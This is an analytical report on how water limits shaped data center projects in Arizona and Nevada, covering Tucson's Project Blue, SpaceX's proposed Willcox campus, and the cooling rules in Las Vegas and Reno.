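On August 6, 2025, the council directed city staff to end negotiations and canceled the annexation hearing. Water was only part of the reason. AZ Luminaria (2025), a local news site, described weeks of growing anger over the project's lack of transparency. Nondisclosure agreements had limited what officials could tell the public, and a 2023 county memo naming Amazon Web Services as the future operator became public only later. Nikki Lee, who represents the part of Tucson next to the site, said the way companies build data centers "is not sustainable".

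The vote kept the land outside the city, which cut off its access to Tucson's water. It did not affect the zoning, which the county had already approved. The sale seemed more at risk because the contract made annexation a condition of closing, and many observers thought the project was dead. Beale replied that only the buyer could waive the condition, because it was there to protect the buyer.

Opponents thought the county could still refuse to sell. But Matt Heinz, a county supervisor who supported the project, told Axios that only criminal or fraudulent conduct would justify stopping the sale, and that a refusal would almost certainly end in court (*Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*). The county received notice on November 10 that the buyer was waiving certain conditions, KGUN 9 reported, and the sale closed in December.

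By refusing, Tucson gave up the pipeline and an estimated $97 million in tax revenue over ten years. It also lost the contract that would have capped Beale's water use and required the company to replace the water it used.

### Air cooling and the loss of Amazon

In September 2025, Beale announced a new closed-loop design that would consume no water for industrial cooling. The company told the county that "less energy is made available for computing", according to the Arizona Daily Star. It did not ask for more electricity, and it gave no figure for the loss. If the loss matched the 8% estimated earlier for a hot afternoon, a 286 MW connection would support about 229 MW of computing instead of 249 MW.

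Beale may also have lost its expected customer because of the redesign. Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star in December 2025 that Amazon had withdrawn because air cooling was incompatible with its operations, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta. Amazon had already said publicly that it had no commitments or agreements to develop the project, so it may have had other reasons to leave.

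If the sources were right, the problem was probably specific to Amazon's designs, because Google's air-cooled data center in Mesa operates in similar heat. But a developer that builds for one large customer can lose a lot of time if that customer's equipment doesn't suit the building.

### The power contract and the December agreement

Less than three weeks after the council's vote, Beale and the local utility, Tucson Electric Power, asked the state to approve a ten-year power agreement. The utility would begin supplying the site in May 2027 and reach 286 MW in 2028. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), which regulates utilities, approved the agreement 4–1 on December 3. The agreement covers only the first of three phases, and Beale will need a new one for each of the other two.

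On December 16 the county supervisors voted 3–2 for a separate agreement with Beale. It requires closed-loop air cooling and limits water use to domestic needs such as bathrooms, kitchens and fire suppression. The state's Department of Water Resources must approve the source of that water. Beale must also meet the county's water management requirements, make "commercially reasonable efforts" to match its electricity use with renewable energy, and donate $15 million to the community.

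In *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project* (2025), board chair Rex Scott called the agreement binding and enforceable. Supervisor Andrés Cano, who voted against it, called it a "press release with an exit door", AZ Luminaria reported. His criticism applies more to the renewable energy promise than to the cooling promise, because evaporative cooling is now impractical with the water available to the site.

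### Two wells and 96 acre-feet

Beale still needed some water, and Tucson lies in an Active Management Area, where pumping groundwater on this scale requires the state's permission. Bobcat Tucson Water LLC obtained permits for two wells on the site in January 2026. The state's reviews found no effect on surrounding wells. By December the wells had been drilled, and the permits allow 96 acre-feet a year, or about 31 million gallons, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026).

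That is 22% of the 440 acre-feet that Beale wanted for the first phase, and 5% of the 1,910 for both sites. Beale told the Arizona Daily Star that the campus would need even less, 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day (17 to 22 acre-feet a year). Filling the cooling loop would take another 1 to 3 million gallons (3 to 9 acre-feet), and manufacturers recommend replacing this water every five to ten years.

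The permitted volume is therefore more than four times the expected use, but it is still too small for Beale to return to evaporative cooling. With full evaporation at a WUE of 1.8, 96 acre-feet would support only about 7.5 MW of computing. Even hybrid cooling, at 0.15, would need about 250 acre-feet a year for a 286 MW site. Beale would have to find much more water to change the design, regardless of how the county enforced its agreement.

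The new plan uses far less water than the city's plan, but it takes that water from the aquifer. The city's plan would have relied on treated wastewater in the long run and required Beale to replace all the water the project used. The refusal was therefore better for residents who cared most about total water use than for those who cared mainly about groundwater, because it replaced a large demand for wastewater with a small new demand on the aquifer.

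### Water to keep down the dust

The most public water dispute since the redesign involved only two acre-feet. In late April 2026, Beale's contractor, Ames Construction, trucked Tucson's water to the site and sprayed it to control dust. City Manager Tim Thomure wrote on May 4 to demand that Beale give the city two acre-feet of water credits in return.

Gioino (2026) used the incident as the Arizona example in *America's data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price*, a Fortune report on developers taking public water without authorization. Beale said the city had issued a permit for temporary water in the normal way, but a city spokesman said the document was only an application for a meter to use inside Tucson Water's service area. The spokesman also said the contractor hadn't disclosed that it would take the water outside the city.

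Beale asked Tucson to annex the land for Project Blue, unlike some developers who, according to Gioino, build just outside city limits to avoid Arizona's requirement for a 100-year water supply. That requirement doesn't apply directly to data centers.

After the project lost the city's water, the county cited it for inadequate dust control on May 8 and 11 and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day. Ames blamed the city for revoking its meter. Beale paused site work while the contractor arranged a source of non-drinking water, and by May 14 Ames had seven 4,000-gallon trucks in use. In July, a Tucson recycling and green-waste business stopped selling water to the construction crews after a public backlash, as Cree reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*.

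Even an air-cooled data center in the desert needs water for dust control from the first day of grading, before any permanent supply is likely to be ready. A city that opposes such a project can therefore slow it, even though the data center will use almost no water once it is running.

### How much of the delay is due to water

Beale now says the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028, about 19 months after the original target of May 2027. The actual delay is probably shorter, because May 2027 was the date for the first delivery of power. The utility planned to increase the supply over the following 18 months, until about November 2028, though Real Estate Daily News gives May 2028 as the date for the full 286 MW. Measured against these dates for full power, the first phase would be one to seven months late.

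Beale had pushed back its planned opening before the dispute over construction water. In December 2025, three months after the redesign, it still said publicly that it would break ground in January and start operating in 2027. By the county fair in April 2026, site work had begun and Beale was giving 2028 as the opening date.

| Event | Main cause | Likely effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Council refuses annexation, August 2025 | Water and politics | Several weeks of redesign, with 2027 still the target afterwards |
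| State reviews the power agreement, August–December 2025 | Power | Little, since power was not due until May 2027 |
| Amazon reportedly withdraws, December 2025 | Air cooling, and so indirectly water | Possibly the largest, because Beale had to find another customer |
| Attorney General Kris Mayes challenges the power approval, January 2026 | Power | Did not prevent site work from starting |
| Opponents sue over the rezoning, January 2026 | Politics and procedure | Did not prevent site work from starting |
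| City stops supplying construction water, May 2026 | Water and politics | A pause in site work, after the target had already moved to 2028 |

Beale hasn't published an explanation for the change, so dividing the delay among its causes is partly guesswork. Direct water problems seem to account for weeks or a few months. The indirect effect could be larger if Amazon did leave over air cooling, since Beale was still seeking partners in May 2026. Ordinary construction delays could also explain much of the delay.

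The lawsuit over the rezoning threatened the project more than the lack of city water did, because Beale could change the design to do without city water but still needed permission to use the land. AZ Luminaria (2026) reported that members of the local No Desert Data Center Coalition argued that the county had given inadequate public notice and asked the court to declare the rezoning invalid.

Project Blue therefore counts as redesigned and somewhat delayed. Beale found a design that could do without water, so water was not a hard constraint. But the second site, where 500 to 700 MW was planned, was supposed to share the reclaimed-water pipeline and lost its water supply in the same vote.

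### Other towns write their rules

Tucson has since closed some of the gaps in its rules. Under its August 2025 ordinance on large water users, the original first phase would have needed a council vote, while the air-cooled version would fall far below the threshold for a vote. In May 2026, the city proposed zoning rules that would ban data centers below that threshold from using drinking water for cooling (City of Tucson, 2026). The council approved regulations for large data centers in August 2026, at a meeting where many residents demanded a total ban. In September it also debated tightening the water ordinance, as Kimbel-Sannit (2026) described in *Kicking the water can*.

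Marana, a town northwest of Tucson, adopted a data center ordinance in December 2024, before it had received any applications. The ordinance bars the town's utility from supplying drinking water for data center cooling. Developers must document another source for cooling, humidity control and similar uses, according to the Town of Marana's *Data Centers*. Every large data center also needs its own rezoning, with public hearings and a council vote.

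Marana's rules have not kept developers away. In January 2026 the town council voted 6–0 to rezone about 661 acres of farmland for a second Beale project, which the developer's representative valued at $5 billion. Opponents gathered petitions for a public vote, but the town rejected them on a technicality, and two lawsuits followed, Tucson Spotlight reported in *Marana data center fight heads to court*. In practice, Marana's policy works much like Tucson's refusal did, because it leaves developers to find their own water or do without, but developers in Marana know this before they choose a design or sign up a customer.

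TMR Investors, a landowner, sued the town of Marana for $350 million, claiming that the town's data center rules had reduced the value of its property. It has offered to drop the suit in exchange for a waiver that could let a developer avoid the rezoning process. The council postponed its vote on the waiver, according to *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception* (Cree, 2026). Such claims rest on Proposition 207, a 2006 Arizona ballot measure that lets owners sue when new local laws lower their property's value. The measure exempts laws that protect public health and safety, so a town's reasons for restricting data centers can affect how much it owes landowners.

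Project Gravel, a proposal south of Tucson, would put eight data center buildings with about 1.6 million square feet of space on 160 acres just outside the town of Sahuarita. The developer, Sahuarita Holdings, wants to rely on a 1969 rezoning for a plant that made lime for nearby mines. If the developer meets the conditions of that rezoning, county staff could approve the project without a vote by the county supervisors (Ferguson 2026, *What is Project Gravel?*).

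The developer hopes to have the whole campus running by 2029, but the county records that Ferguson reviewed contain no estimate of its water or electricity use. The supervisors would have to vote on the campus's electrical substation, though they may have little power to reject one that meets the county's criteria. The flood control district has already rejected the drainage plan, which the developer can revise.

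Pima County had influence over Project Blue because it owned the land and Beale wanted its cooperation. It would have less influence over Project Gravel unless it can apply new rules to that site. Cree (2026) reports in *Pima County ponders tougher data center rules* that the county is considering zoning requirements for cooling systems, noise and distance from neighbours, with a decision due in December 2026.

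Sahuarita faces a separate proposal at Rancho Sahuarita, a development in the town. Residents protested in September over rumours of a data center, though officials said at the time that they had received no application. By late November the town was seeking residents' views on its industrial zoning rules. The debate has also spread east to Cochise County, where SpaceX has proposed a campus in a basin that depends on groundwater.

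## SpaceX's proposed campus in the Willcox groundwater basin

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, wants to build a 6-gigawatt data center near Willcox, about 80 miles east of Tucson. That is more than twice the combined capacity of the data centers now operating in Maricopa County. No river or canal supplies the area, and its farms and homes depend on an aquifer whose water level is falling. SpaceX plans to cool the campus without evaporating water and estimates that the campus would use 7 to 10 acre-feet of water a year. The local county planning commission will consider the proposal on December 9, 2026.

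### The application and the public claims

Tombstone Resources, a SpaceX subsidiary, applied for a special use permit on October 30. SpaceX replaced that application with a 175-page version dated November 30. Tucson Daily Brief's *Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission* (2026) summarizes the new version, which proposes up to nine single-story computing buildings of about 493,000 square feet each, next to the Apache Generating Station, an existing power plant. SpaceX would build them in four phases, starting in April 2027.

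Two electric cooperatives would supply the campus from the grid. The neighboring power plant has no direct contract to serve it, and SpaceX and one of the cooperatives would buy wholesale power from across the West. The application includes no on-site power plant, only natural-gas standby generators of about 10 MW per building. Nine of those would cover 1.5% of the full load.

The campus would use dry coolers instead of cooling towers, and SpaceX would not drill a new well. The 7 to 10 acre-feet of water a year would go mostly to drinking water and restrooms. For the 1,000 permanent workers SpaceX expects, the total comes to 6 to 9 gallons per person per day, which is plausible for sinks and toilets but leaves almost nothing for cooling.

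Musk himself has mostly contributed the name, Colossus 3. Migoya reported in *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* that he revealed it in late November. SpaceX has made broader claims in announcements and posts on X, and Tucson Daily Brief's *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (2026) compared several of them with the application.

| Subject | SpaceX's public statements | The application | Conditions proposed by county staff |
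|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | More than $50 billion | No total in the version on file in late November | None |
| Gas power | "No gas plant" | Grid power, with gas standby generators | No power for a phase until the cooperatives confirm supply |
| Water | "No industrial water use" | 7–10 acre-feet a year | 15 acre-feet a year for routine use, no new wells and no groundwater for cooling |
| Grid upgrades | $3.6 billion | About $3.6 billion, paid by SpaceX over four phases | Letters on available power before each phase |
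| Household electricity bills | Up to 40% lower | 10–40% lower for qualified accounts, subject to approvals and negotiations | None |

The annual water estimate leaves out three uses. One is the initial fill of the cooling loops, which SpaceX estimates will take 3 to 6 million gallons (9 to 18 acre-feet). This may be low, since Beale expects to need up to 3 million gallons for its much smaller campus near Tucson. But even ten times SpaceX's estimate would be a one-time use of less than 200 acre-feet.

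Construction could use several times as much water a year as the finished campus. At Project Blue's 290-acre site, the contractor had seven 4,000-gallon trucks for dust control. If each sprayed one load a day, watering 747 acres at the same rate would take about 80 acre-feet a year. The actual amount could be lower, because SpaceX would probably not grade all the land at once, or higher, because trucks can make several trips a day. The company plans to use treated wastewater from the power plant or bring in other water. There is no river supply nearby, so the plant's wastewater almost certainly began as groundwater, but reusing it would not necessarily increase pumping.

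The third omission is the water that power plants consume to generate the campus's electricity. The amount depends on which plants are used, and the evidence so far is mixed. A utility executive expects the campus to rely largely on solar and wind power, which need very little water (Davis, *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says*). But SpaceX won't commit to renewable energy in writing (Davis, *Utility CEO*). *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026) relays a report by the radio station KJZZ that gas turbines may fill a gap in supply. The application doesn't include turbines, so it gives no water figure for them.

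Dry cooling should be easier in Willcox than in Phoenix. Willcox is about 4,200 feet above sea level and has cooler summers, so the temperature less often exceeds 104°F, above which a site using 45°C coolant would need chillers. But the air is about a seventh thinner than at sea level, so SpaceX would need larger radiators or more fans. If dry cooling still took 8% of the site's power on a hot afternoon, it would use 480 MW. SpaceX plans 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which could supply that much power for 50 hours, although it may need them for other purposes.

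### What the commission will decide

The commission can approve the permit, approve it with conditions, deny it or continue the hearing on a later date. Its decision will be final unless someone appeals to the county's Board of Supervisors. County staff recommend approval with 13 conditions, which the commission doesn't have to adopt.

The water conditions matter because the county's zoning rules don't limit how much water a project can use, as Tucson Daily Brief's *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (2026) notes. If the commission adopts the conditions, they become enforceable terms of the permit. The 15 acre-foot cap would support only about 1.2 MW of computing with fully evaporative cooling at a WUE of 1.8, but the conditions would let SpaceX reuse the power plant's treated wastewater for cooling.

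The permit would at first cover the 747 acres in the county's public notice, but SpaceX owns, is buying or plans to use about 1,351 acres. County staff could add land to the permit later without another commission vote if the change didn't make things noticeably worse for neighbors.

A yes vote would settle the land use, but the Arizona Corporation Commission would still have to approve the electric service agreement, and the supervisors would have to approve a development agreement before the first building permit. County officials think their part of the process could finish by April or May, according to Focal News' *Cochise County Chair* (2026).

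Attorney General Kris Mayes asked the commission in November to wait until state and federal reviews were complete. If it voted anyway, Mayes wanted the permit to take effect only after all state and federal approvals were granted. SpaceX replied that the other agencies would make their own decisions and that waiting would only delay them. SpaceX has the better argument on water used at the site, because the commission can set a binding limit now. Waiting would be more useful for judging the water used to generate electricity, since the power agreement could show where the electricity will come from.

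### A falling aquifer and new state rules

Farms in the Willcox basin pump groundwater faster than rain and snow replace it, and the basin has had dry wells, sinking land and cracks in the ground. Household wells are usually shallower than irrigation wells, so they tend to go dry first as the water table drops. Pumping can also drain layers of clay, which then compact under the weight of the ground above. The land sinks and may crack, and the compacted clay can never hold as much water again.

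For decades, the basin lay outside the Active Management Areas (AMAs) of the 1980 groundwater law, so landowners could drill deep wells and irrigate more land. Local voters rejected a proposal to create an AMA in November 2022. State law also lets the Department of Water Resources create one without a vote if an area needs regulation to preserve its groundwater, or if sinking land threatens property or the aquifer's storage capacity. The department created an AMA for the Willcox basin this way, effective January 2025.

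The new AMA gives landowners a "grandfathered" right to keep irrigating land they irrigated in the five years before the state began creating it. Nobody can irrigate new land, but existing farms can still pump more water than nature replaces. Later conservation rules may reduce their use but are unlikely to balance the aquifer quickly.

New industrial users now need a right or permit to pump from a large well. A company can buy a right based on someone else's past industrial pumping, apply for a permit for new industrial pumping, or buy a farm and permanently retire the land from irrigation. If it retires a farm, the farm's right becomes a non-irrigation right of at most 3 acre-feet per acre a year, which the owner can sell only with the land.

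A data center can therefore replace a farm in the Willcox basin much as a factory can buy a senior water right on a river. But in the basin, an old right doesn't guarantee water, because the owner has to drill deeper if the water table falls below the pump.

### How much farmland the campus would replace

The amount of farmland SpaceX would have to retire depends almost entirely on the cooling system. If the 6 GW includes cooling and other overhead at a PUE of 1.2, the campus would have 5 GW of computing, which would use 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours running all year. Fully evaporative cooling at a WUE of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour would take 78.8 billion litres of water, or about 64,000 acre-feet. At 3 acre-feet per acre, SpaceX would have to retire about 21,300 acres, or 33 square miles.

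The City of Willcox wants SpaceX to pay nearby farms to cut their pumping by twice the amount of water the campus uses. The last column of the table shows how much farmland would have to be retired if each acre saved 3 acre-feet.

| Cooling system | Water (acre-feet a year) | Farmland retired to supply it (acres) | Farmland retired to offset it twice (acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaporation, WUE of 1.8 | 64,000 | 21,300 | 42,600 |
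| Hybrid, WUE of 0.15 | 5,300 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Dry, SpaceX's upper estimate | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Dry, at the proposed county cap | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The evaporative figure could be higher or lower. If the campus averaged 80% of its full load, it would need to retire 17,000 acres. If the WUE counted only the water consumed, and the site evaporated three-quarters of what it pumped, it would have to pump 85,000 acre-feet at full load and retire about 28,400 acres.

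SpaceX could probably afford the farmland. Even at $20,000 an acre, 21,300 acres would cost about $430 million, less than 1% of the $50 billion the company says it will invest. But it would also need to find enough willing sellers, convert their water rights, connect wells across a large area and persuade the county to accept the loss of so much farming. Dry cooling avoids these obstacles, so it is the obvious choice even if it costs more to build and uses more electricity.

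Cooling towers usually evaporate a larger share of their water than crops do, so a campus with evaporative cooling could drain the aquifer faster than the farms it replaced. The difference hardly matters for a campus that needs only as much water as five acres of crops.

### Why residents still object

More than 1,000 people and groups had sent the county comments by early December, and staff described the response as "overwhelmingly opposed". The letters against the project fill 2,672 pages and those in favor 216, though page counts are a poor measure of opinion. Nearly 300 people attended a town hall with Mayes on December 3 (Mendoza, 2026, *Cochise County residents voice opposition to proposed SpaceX data center*). Attendees raised concerns about water, electricity, public health and a lack of transparency.

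Focal News' *SpaceX's $50B Cochise County data center plan pits jobs against groundwater* (2026) reports that critics complained the county had not shown how much water the campus would consume or how it would affect nearby households. The application answers the first complaint for water used on the site, which would be very little, but not for water used to generate the campus's electricity. Residents who have watched the water table fall may also doubt that the county would enforce a limit against its largest taxpayer.

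Some objections are not about water. Tara Clayton of Rural Arizona Action, an organizing group, said the campus would disproportionately affect the daily lives of people nearby. County staff agree that the dust and noise, especially during construction, can't be fully mitigated.

Farmers have a different interest from households with shallow wells. They hold most of the basin's pumping rights, so SpaceX could have paid many of them to stop irrigating if the campus used evaporative cooling. Those who kept farming might have faced higher land prices and a smaller farm economy. A dry-cooled campus would not compete with farmers for much water, but few of them would have a buyer. At the proposed cap, even the City of Willcox's two-for-one offset would reduce farm pumping by only 30 acre-feet a year, which would do almost nothing for the aquifer.

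The city said it "is not opposed to the proposal". Frank Antenori, who chairs the Board of Supervisors, supports it because of the jobs and tax revenue. He has said SpaceX promised to use no groundwater. The proposed conditions are slightly looser, barring groundwater for cooling but allowing it for drinking and restrooms.

SpaceX says it would accept enforceable water limits for the life of the campus, including a way to check compliance. The limits would barely restrict the company if it builds what it has proposed. But they would make it hard to switch to evaporative cooling later, because SpaceX would need both a permit change from the county and a large new supply of water.

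Electricity is a much larger obstacle. The campus would need close to 20% of Arizona's current generating capacity, according to Mayes (Davis, 2026, *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk*). The project will eventually need new transmission lines, and the cooperatives must confirm that enough power is available before each phase can connect. Fort Huachuca, an Army post that tests electronics in the area, has also asked for a Defense Department review of the batteries. Any of these could delay the campus or reduce its size even if the commission approves it on December 9.

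## Las Vegas and Reno

The Las Vegas Valley bans evaporative cooling in new commercial buildings, including data centers. Near Reno, in northern Nevada, companies can still evaporate water to cool their servers, and a 16-mile pipeline brings them treated wastewater for this. The difference comes largely from where each region's wastewater goes. Las Vegas sends its wastewater back to Lake Mead and is allowed to take out more river water in exchange. Reno's wastewater flows down the Truckee River to Pyramid Lake, and Reno's water utility earns no similar credit for it.

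### Why evaporated water counts against Nevada's share

Nevada has the right to consume 300,000 acre-feet of Colorado River water a year. It can withdraw more than that because each acre-foot of treated wastewater it returns to Lake Mead earns a return-flow credit, which lets it take out another acre-foot. According to the Southern Nevada Water Authority's *2026 Water Resource Plan* (2026), about 45% of the water used in its service area becomes treated wastewater, and the region recycles 99% of that, mostly through these credits.

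Nevada returned 245,000 acre-feet to Lake Mead in one recent year, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Southern Nevada consumed 212,000 acre-feet in 2024. At those rates, the state can withdraw more than 450,000 acre-feet a year, one and a half times its allocation, and stay well within its legal limit.

If a hotel takes 100 acre-feet of water for showers and toilets and 95 return to the lake, Nevada has consumed 5. If a data center takes 100 and evaporates 75, Nevada has consumed 75, or 15 times as much.

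Using reclaimed water for cooling, as Tucson planned to do for Project Blue, would not help in Las Vegas. Wastewater that evaporates from a cooling tower can't return to Lake Mead, so the region would lose about as much in return-flow credits as it saved in drinking water.

Las Vegas is less exposed to the river shortage than Phoenix is. Its newest intake and pumping station can draw water from Lake Mead down to an elevation of 875 feet, about 20 feet below the level at which Hoover Dam can no longer release water. The Southern Nevada Water Authority has also stored 2.2 million acre-feet in Lake Mead and in underground reserves in three states, although it could lose access to the part in Lake Mead if the lake falls far enough.

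Nevada's allocation drops to 250,000 acre-feet in 2027, which is still 38,000 more than southern Nevada consumed in 2024. In principle, that margin could cool almost 3 gigawatts of computing at 1.8 liters evaporated per kilowatt-hour. But the region expects its population to keep growing, and the cuts after 2028 could be larger. A 2023 state law also lets the authority's board limit single-family homes to about 163,000 gallons a year once the allocation falls to 270,000 acre-feet or less, as it will in 2027. Because the region may have to ration household water, it has a strong reason to keep new industrial users from evaporating water.

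### The ban and its exemptions

Landscaping consumes more water than anything else in southern Nevada, and evaporative cooling comes second. The Las Vegas Valley Water District, the area's largest retail supplier, says cooling uses nearly 10% of the state's Colorado River allocation. In December 2021 the Southern Nevada Water Authority's board backed a moratorium on new evaporative cooling systems, and local water suppliers and cities then added it to their own rules. The water district adopted its version in November 2022.

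*What Developers Need to Know About, Amidst the Water Drought*, by Holmes and Alires, lists the rule's three deadlines. To use evaporative cooling, a developer had to apply for a building permit before September 1, 2023, receive it before February 1, 2024, and finish construction before February 1, 2026. Henderson, the city southeast of Las Vegas, adopted matching dates. A 2023 state law, AB 97, confirmed that local governments could impose such bans.

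The ban applies to every kind of commercial and industrial building, including new hotels. Owners of existing evaporative systems can keep them. Credico reported in *Henderson council votes to ban evaporative cooling in future projects* that they can also replace a broken system with another evaporative one that uses no more water. Tenants fitting out a building whose shell met the permit deadlines can also install evaporative cooling, which could matter for data centers because operators often fill a building in stages.

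Twenty-three data centers in the Las Vegas Valley used about 716 million gallons of water, or 2,200 acre-feet, in 2024, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Southern Nevada data centers used a ton of water in 2024*. That is less than a tenth of the water that evaporative cooling consumes in the region. Casinos, schools and large stores also use evaporative cooling.

Two companies use most of the data centers' water. The table's figures come from city and utility records that the television station KTNV obtained for *Water required*, except Flexential's, which is for 2024 and comes from the Review-Journal.

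| Data center | Cooling | Million gallons in 2025 | Acre-feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Henderson | Evaporative | 404 | 1,240 |
| Switch, southwest Las Vegas (several buildings) | Mainly evaporative | 339 | 1,040 |
| Flexential, North Las Vegas | Partly evaporative | 20 (2024) | 61 |
| NOVVA, North Las Vegas | Closed loop, under the new rules | 0.55 | 1.7 |

The sites differ in size, so these figures don't measure efficiency. But NOVVA's total is so low that the site can't be evaporating much water.

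Reports on Google's site have confused withdrawal with consumption. The site used 352 million gallons in 2024, or 1,081 acre-feet. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada’s data center boom is a power, water conundrum* described this as water that did not return to Lake Mead, but a later story in the same newspaper, *Google runs Southern Nevada’s thirstiest data center. UNLV students have a solution* (2025), called it the amount withdrawn. The second description is probably right, because Henzl and McKenna (2026), in *Data Center Water and Electricity Consumption in Nevada*, cite Google's own figure of just over 630 acre-feet consumed that year, or 58% of 1,081. The rest would have gone to the sewer and earned credits.

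The exemptions let older sites increase their water use. Use at Google's Henderson site rose by 15% between 2024 and 2025, long after the deadline for new permits. The water authority offers rebates to owners who switch to dry cooling, but it can't use the ban to make them switch. Google says that in 2023 its projects with local organizations replenished more water in the Colorado River Basin than the Henderson site consumed.

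### Cooling changed, but growth is harder to judge

Technology companies have proposed several data centers in the valley since the ban took effect, all of which would use closed-loop cooling and consume almost no water, according to John Entsminger, the water authority's general manager. "They can be built without consuming any more water," he told state lawmakers in March 2026, Halaly reports in *The data center 'tsunami' has flooded Nevada*.

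Henderson approved a 300-acre campus for the developer Trammell Crow in 2025. In June 2026 Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, approved another building for Switch. Switch says in *Responsible Data Centers* that all its future data centers, in Nevada and elsewhere, will use the closed-loop design it has used since 2022. Since this includes places that still allow evaporative cooling, Switch probably doesn't expect the design to make its data centers uncompetitive.

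The ban clearly changed how companies cool new data centers, but it is less clear whether it also led some to build in the north instead. Henzl and McKenna list capacity in the three main counties, using data from a national laboratory.

| Capacity in early 2026 (MW) | Clark County (Las Vegas) | Storey County (Tahoe-Reno Industrial Center) | Washoe County (Reno) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 426 | 70 | 217 |
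| Under construction | 0 | 475 | 20 |
| Planned | 414 | 5,495 | 5 |

The operating figures are probably too low. They add up to 713 MW, but the same report cites an estimate that Nevada's data centers used 8.6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 980 MW. That estimate could also be too high. Neither error would change the main finding that Storey County has more than 90% of the planned capacity.

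The northern cluster is older than the ban, so the ban can't explain why developers first built there instead of in Las Vegas. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that Google bought 1,210 acres at the industrial center in 2017, when Switch was already there. The north also has cheap land and is closer to the San Francisco Bay Area. Scott Whittemore, a consultant who helps technology companies secure power, told the Review-Journal that the availability of electricity alone decides where data centers go.

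Electricity is scarce in both regions. NV Energy is the main utility in both. Halaly reports in *The nation's data center debate has reached Southern Nevada* that by June 2026, 39 data center projects had requested 16,530 MW from the utility, twice the state's combined peak capacity of 8,241 MW. Some of these requests are speculative, since developers often apply to several utilities for the same project.

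The industry's lobbying suggests that the ban burdens developers somewhat. A failed bill in the 2025 legislature would have stopped the water authority from enforcing it, and the Nevada Data Center Alliance, a trade group, opposes extending it to the whole state. Dry cooling takes power away from computing on hot afternoons, and some developers evidently want to keep the option of evaporative cooling. Still, no publicly known project has left Las Vegas because of the ban, and the 414 MW of planned capacity suggests that developers can build under it. If the planned sites were cooled entirely by evaporation, at a WUE of 1.8 and a PUE of 1.2, they would use about 4,400 acre-feet of water a year, twice what the valley's existing data centers use.

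### A pipeline for the Tahoe-Reno Industrial Center

The Tahoe-Reno Industrial Center is a 107,000-acre business park east of Reno. It contains Tesla's battery factory and data centers for Google and Switch, and developers including Tract and Vantage plan more. Its water comes from the TRI General Improvement District, a special district that Storey County set up in 2000.

The district holds rights to more than 4 billion gallons a year (12,300 acre-feet), mostly groundwater and treated wastewater. It can also take up to 325 million gallons (1,000 acre-feet) a year from the Truckee River when needed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *As AI data centers multiply across the Mountain West* (2025). It can't easily get more groundwater, because in 2019 the state engineer refused new groundwater rights in the basin that partly supplies the park, where all the water was already allocated.

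Wastewater from Reno and neighboring Sparks offered another source. The pipeline can carry 4,000 acre-feet a year from the cities' treatment plant to a 2,000 acre-foot reservoir at the park. Switch asked the state to help finance it in a 2018 proposal. The district then had to settle a dispute with a landowning family and reroute the line, as NNBW's *Water district agrees to settle eminent domain case* reported. Construction began in October 2021.

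ENR's *Pipeline will bring water to Reno industrial park* put the pipeline's cost at $32 million and said the park and Switch were building it. Switch says it funded the pipeline, but Data Center Dynamics' *Switch and Tahoe Reno Industrial Center to build water pipeline* describes a partnership that included the state and local governments. According to The Nevada Independent, the state had considered issuing $35 million in bonds that companies at the park would have had to repay. At $32 million, the pipeline cost $8,000 per acre-foot of annual capacity, or about $10 million for enough to supply a 100 MW site cooled entirely by evaporation.

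The cities benefit too. The Fernley Reporter noted that Reno could put off treatment plant upgrades costing $30 million to $250 million by sending some of its treated water to the park, because water for industry doesn't have to be as clean as water released into the river.

The improvement district controls the reservoir and supplies its water to customers in the park. Switch planned to use the water in cooling towers and send the leftover mineral-heavy water back to the district for treatment, according to the Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *NS2024517 Fact Sheet*. The company is building a $100 million plant to purify more than 650 million gallons a year, about half of what the pipeline can carry. Switch no longer designs buildings that need water for cooling, so much of the future demand could come from its older buildings and other companies.

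The pipeline is small compared with the planned growth. Henzl and McKenna estimate cooling water use for 12 data center projects in NV Energy's 2024 plan. The projects would use 25.6 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year by 2033, and about 96% of that growth is in the north. The table applies this share to each of their three water estimates.

| Estimate | WUE (litres per kWh) | Cooling water in the north (acre-feet a year) | Share a full pipeline could supply |
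|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.24 | 4,800 | 83% |
| Medium | 0.465 | 9,300 | 43% |
| High | 1.80 | 35,900 | 11% |

If all these projects were in the industrial center, the high estimate would be almost three times the district's total water rights, which also have to supply Tesla and other businesses. Northern Nevada has no ban, but most of the planned capacity can't rely on full evaporation unless the district finds a lot more water. Its manager, Shari Whalen, says the district has no plans to bring in water from elsewhere and makes sure customers have a supply before they break ground.

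Google says its data centers near Reno use air cooling, which takes less water than evaporative cooling, according to Colorado Public Radio's *As AI data centers multiply across the Mountain West* (2025). Other operators there did not answer the reporter's questions. Evaporative cooling is still legal near Reno. Google does use it in Henderson, where new evaporative systems are no longer allowed.

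### Less water for Pyramid Lake

The Truckee River starts at Lake Tahoe, passes through Reno and ends in Pyramid Lake, on the reservation of the Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe. The lake has no outlet and depends on the river to replace what it loses to evaporation. The cui-ui, an endangered fish found nowhere else, lives in the lake and swims up the river to spawn.

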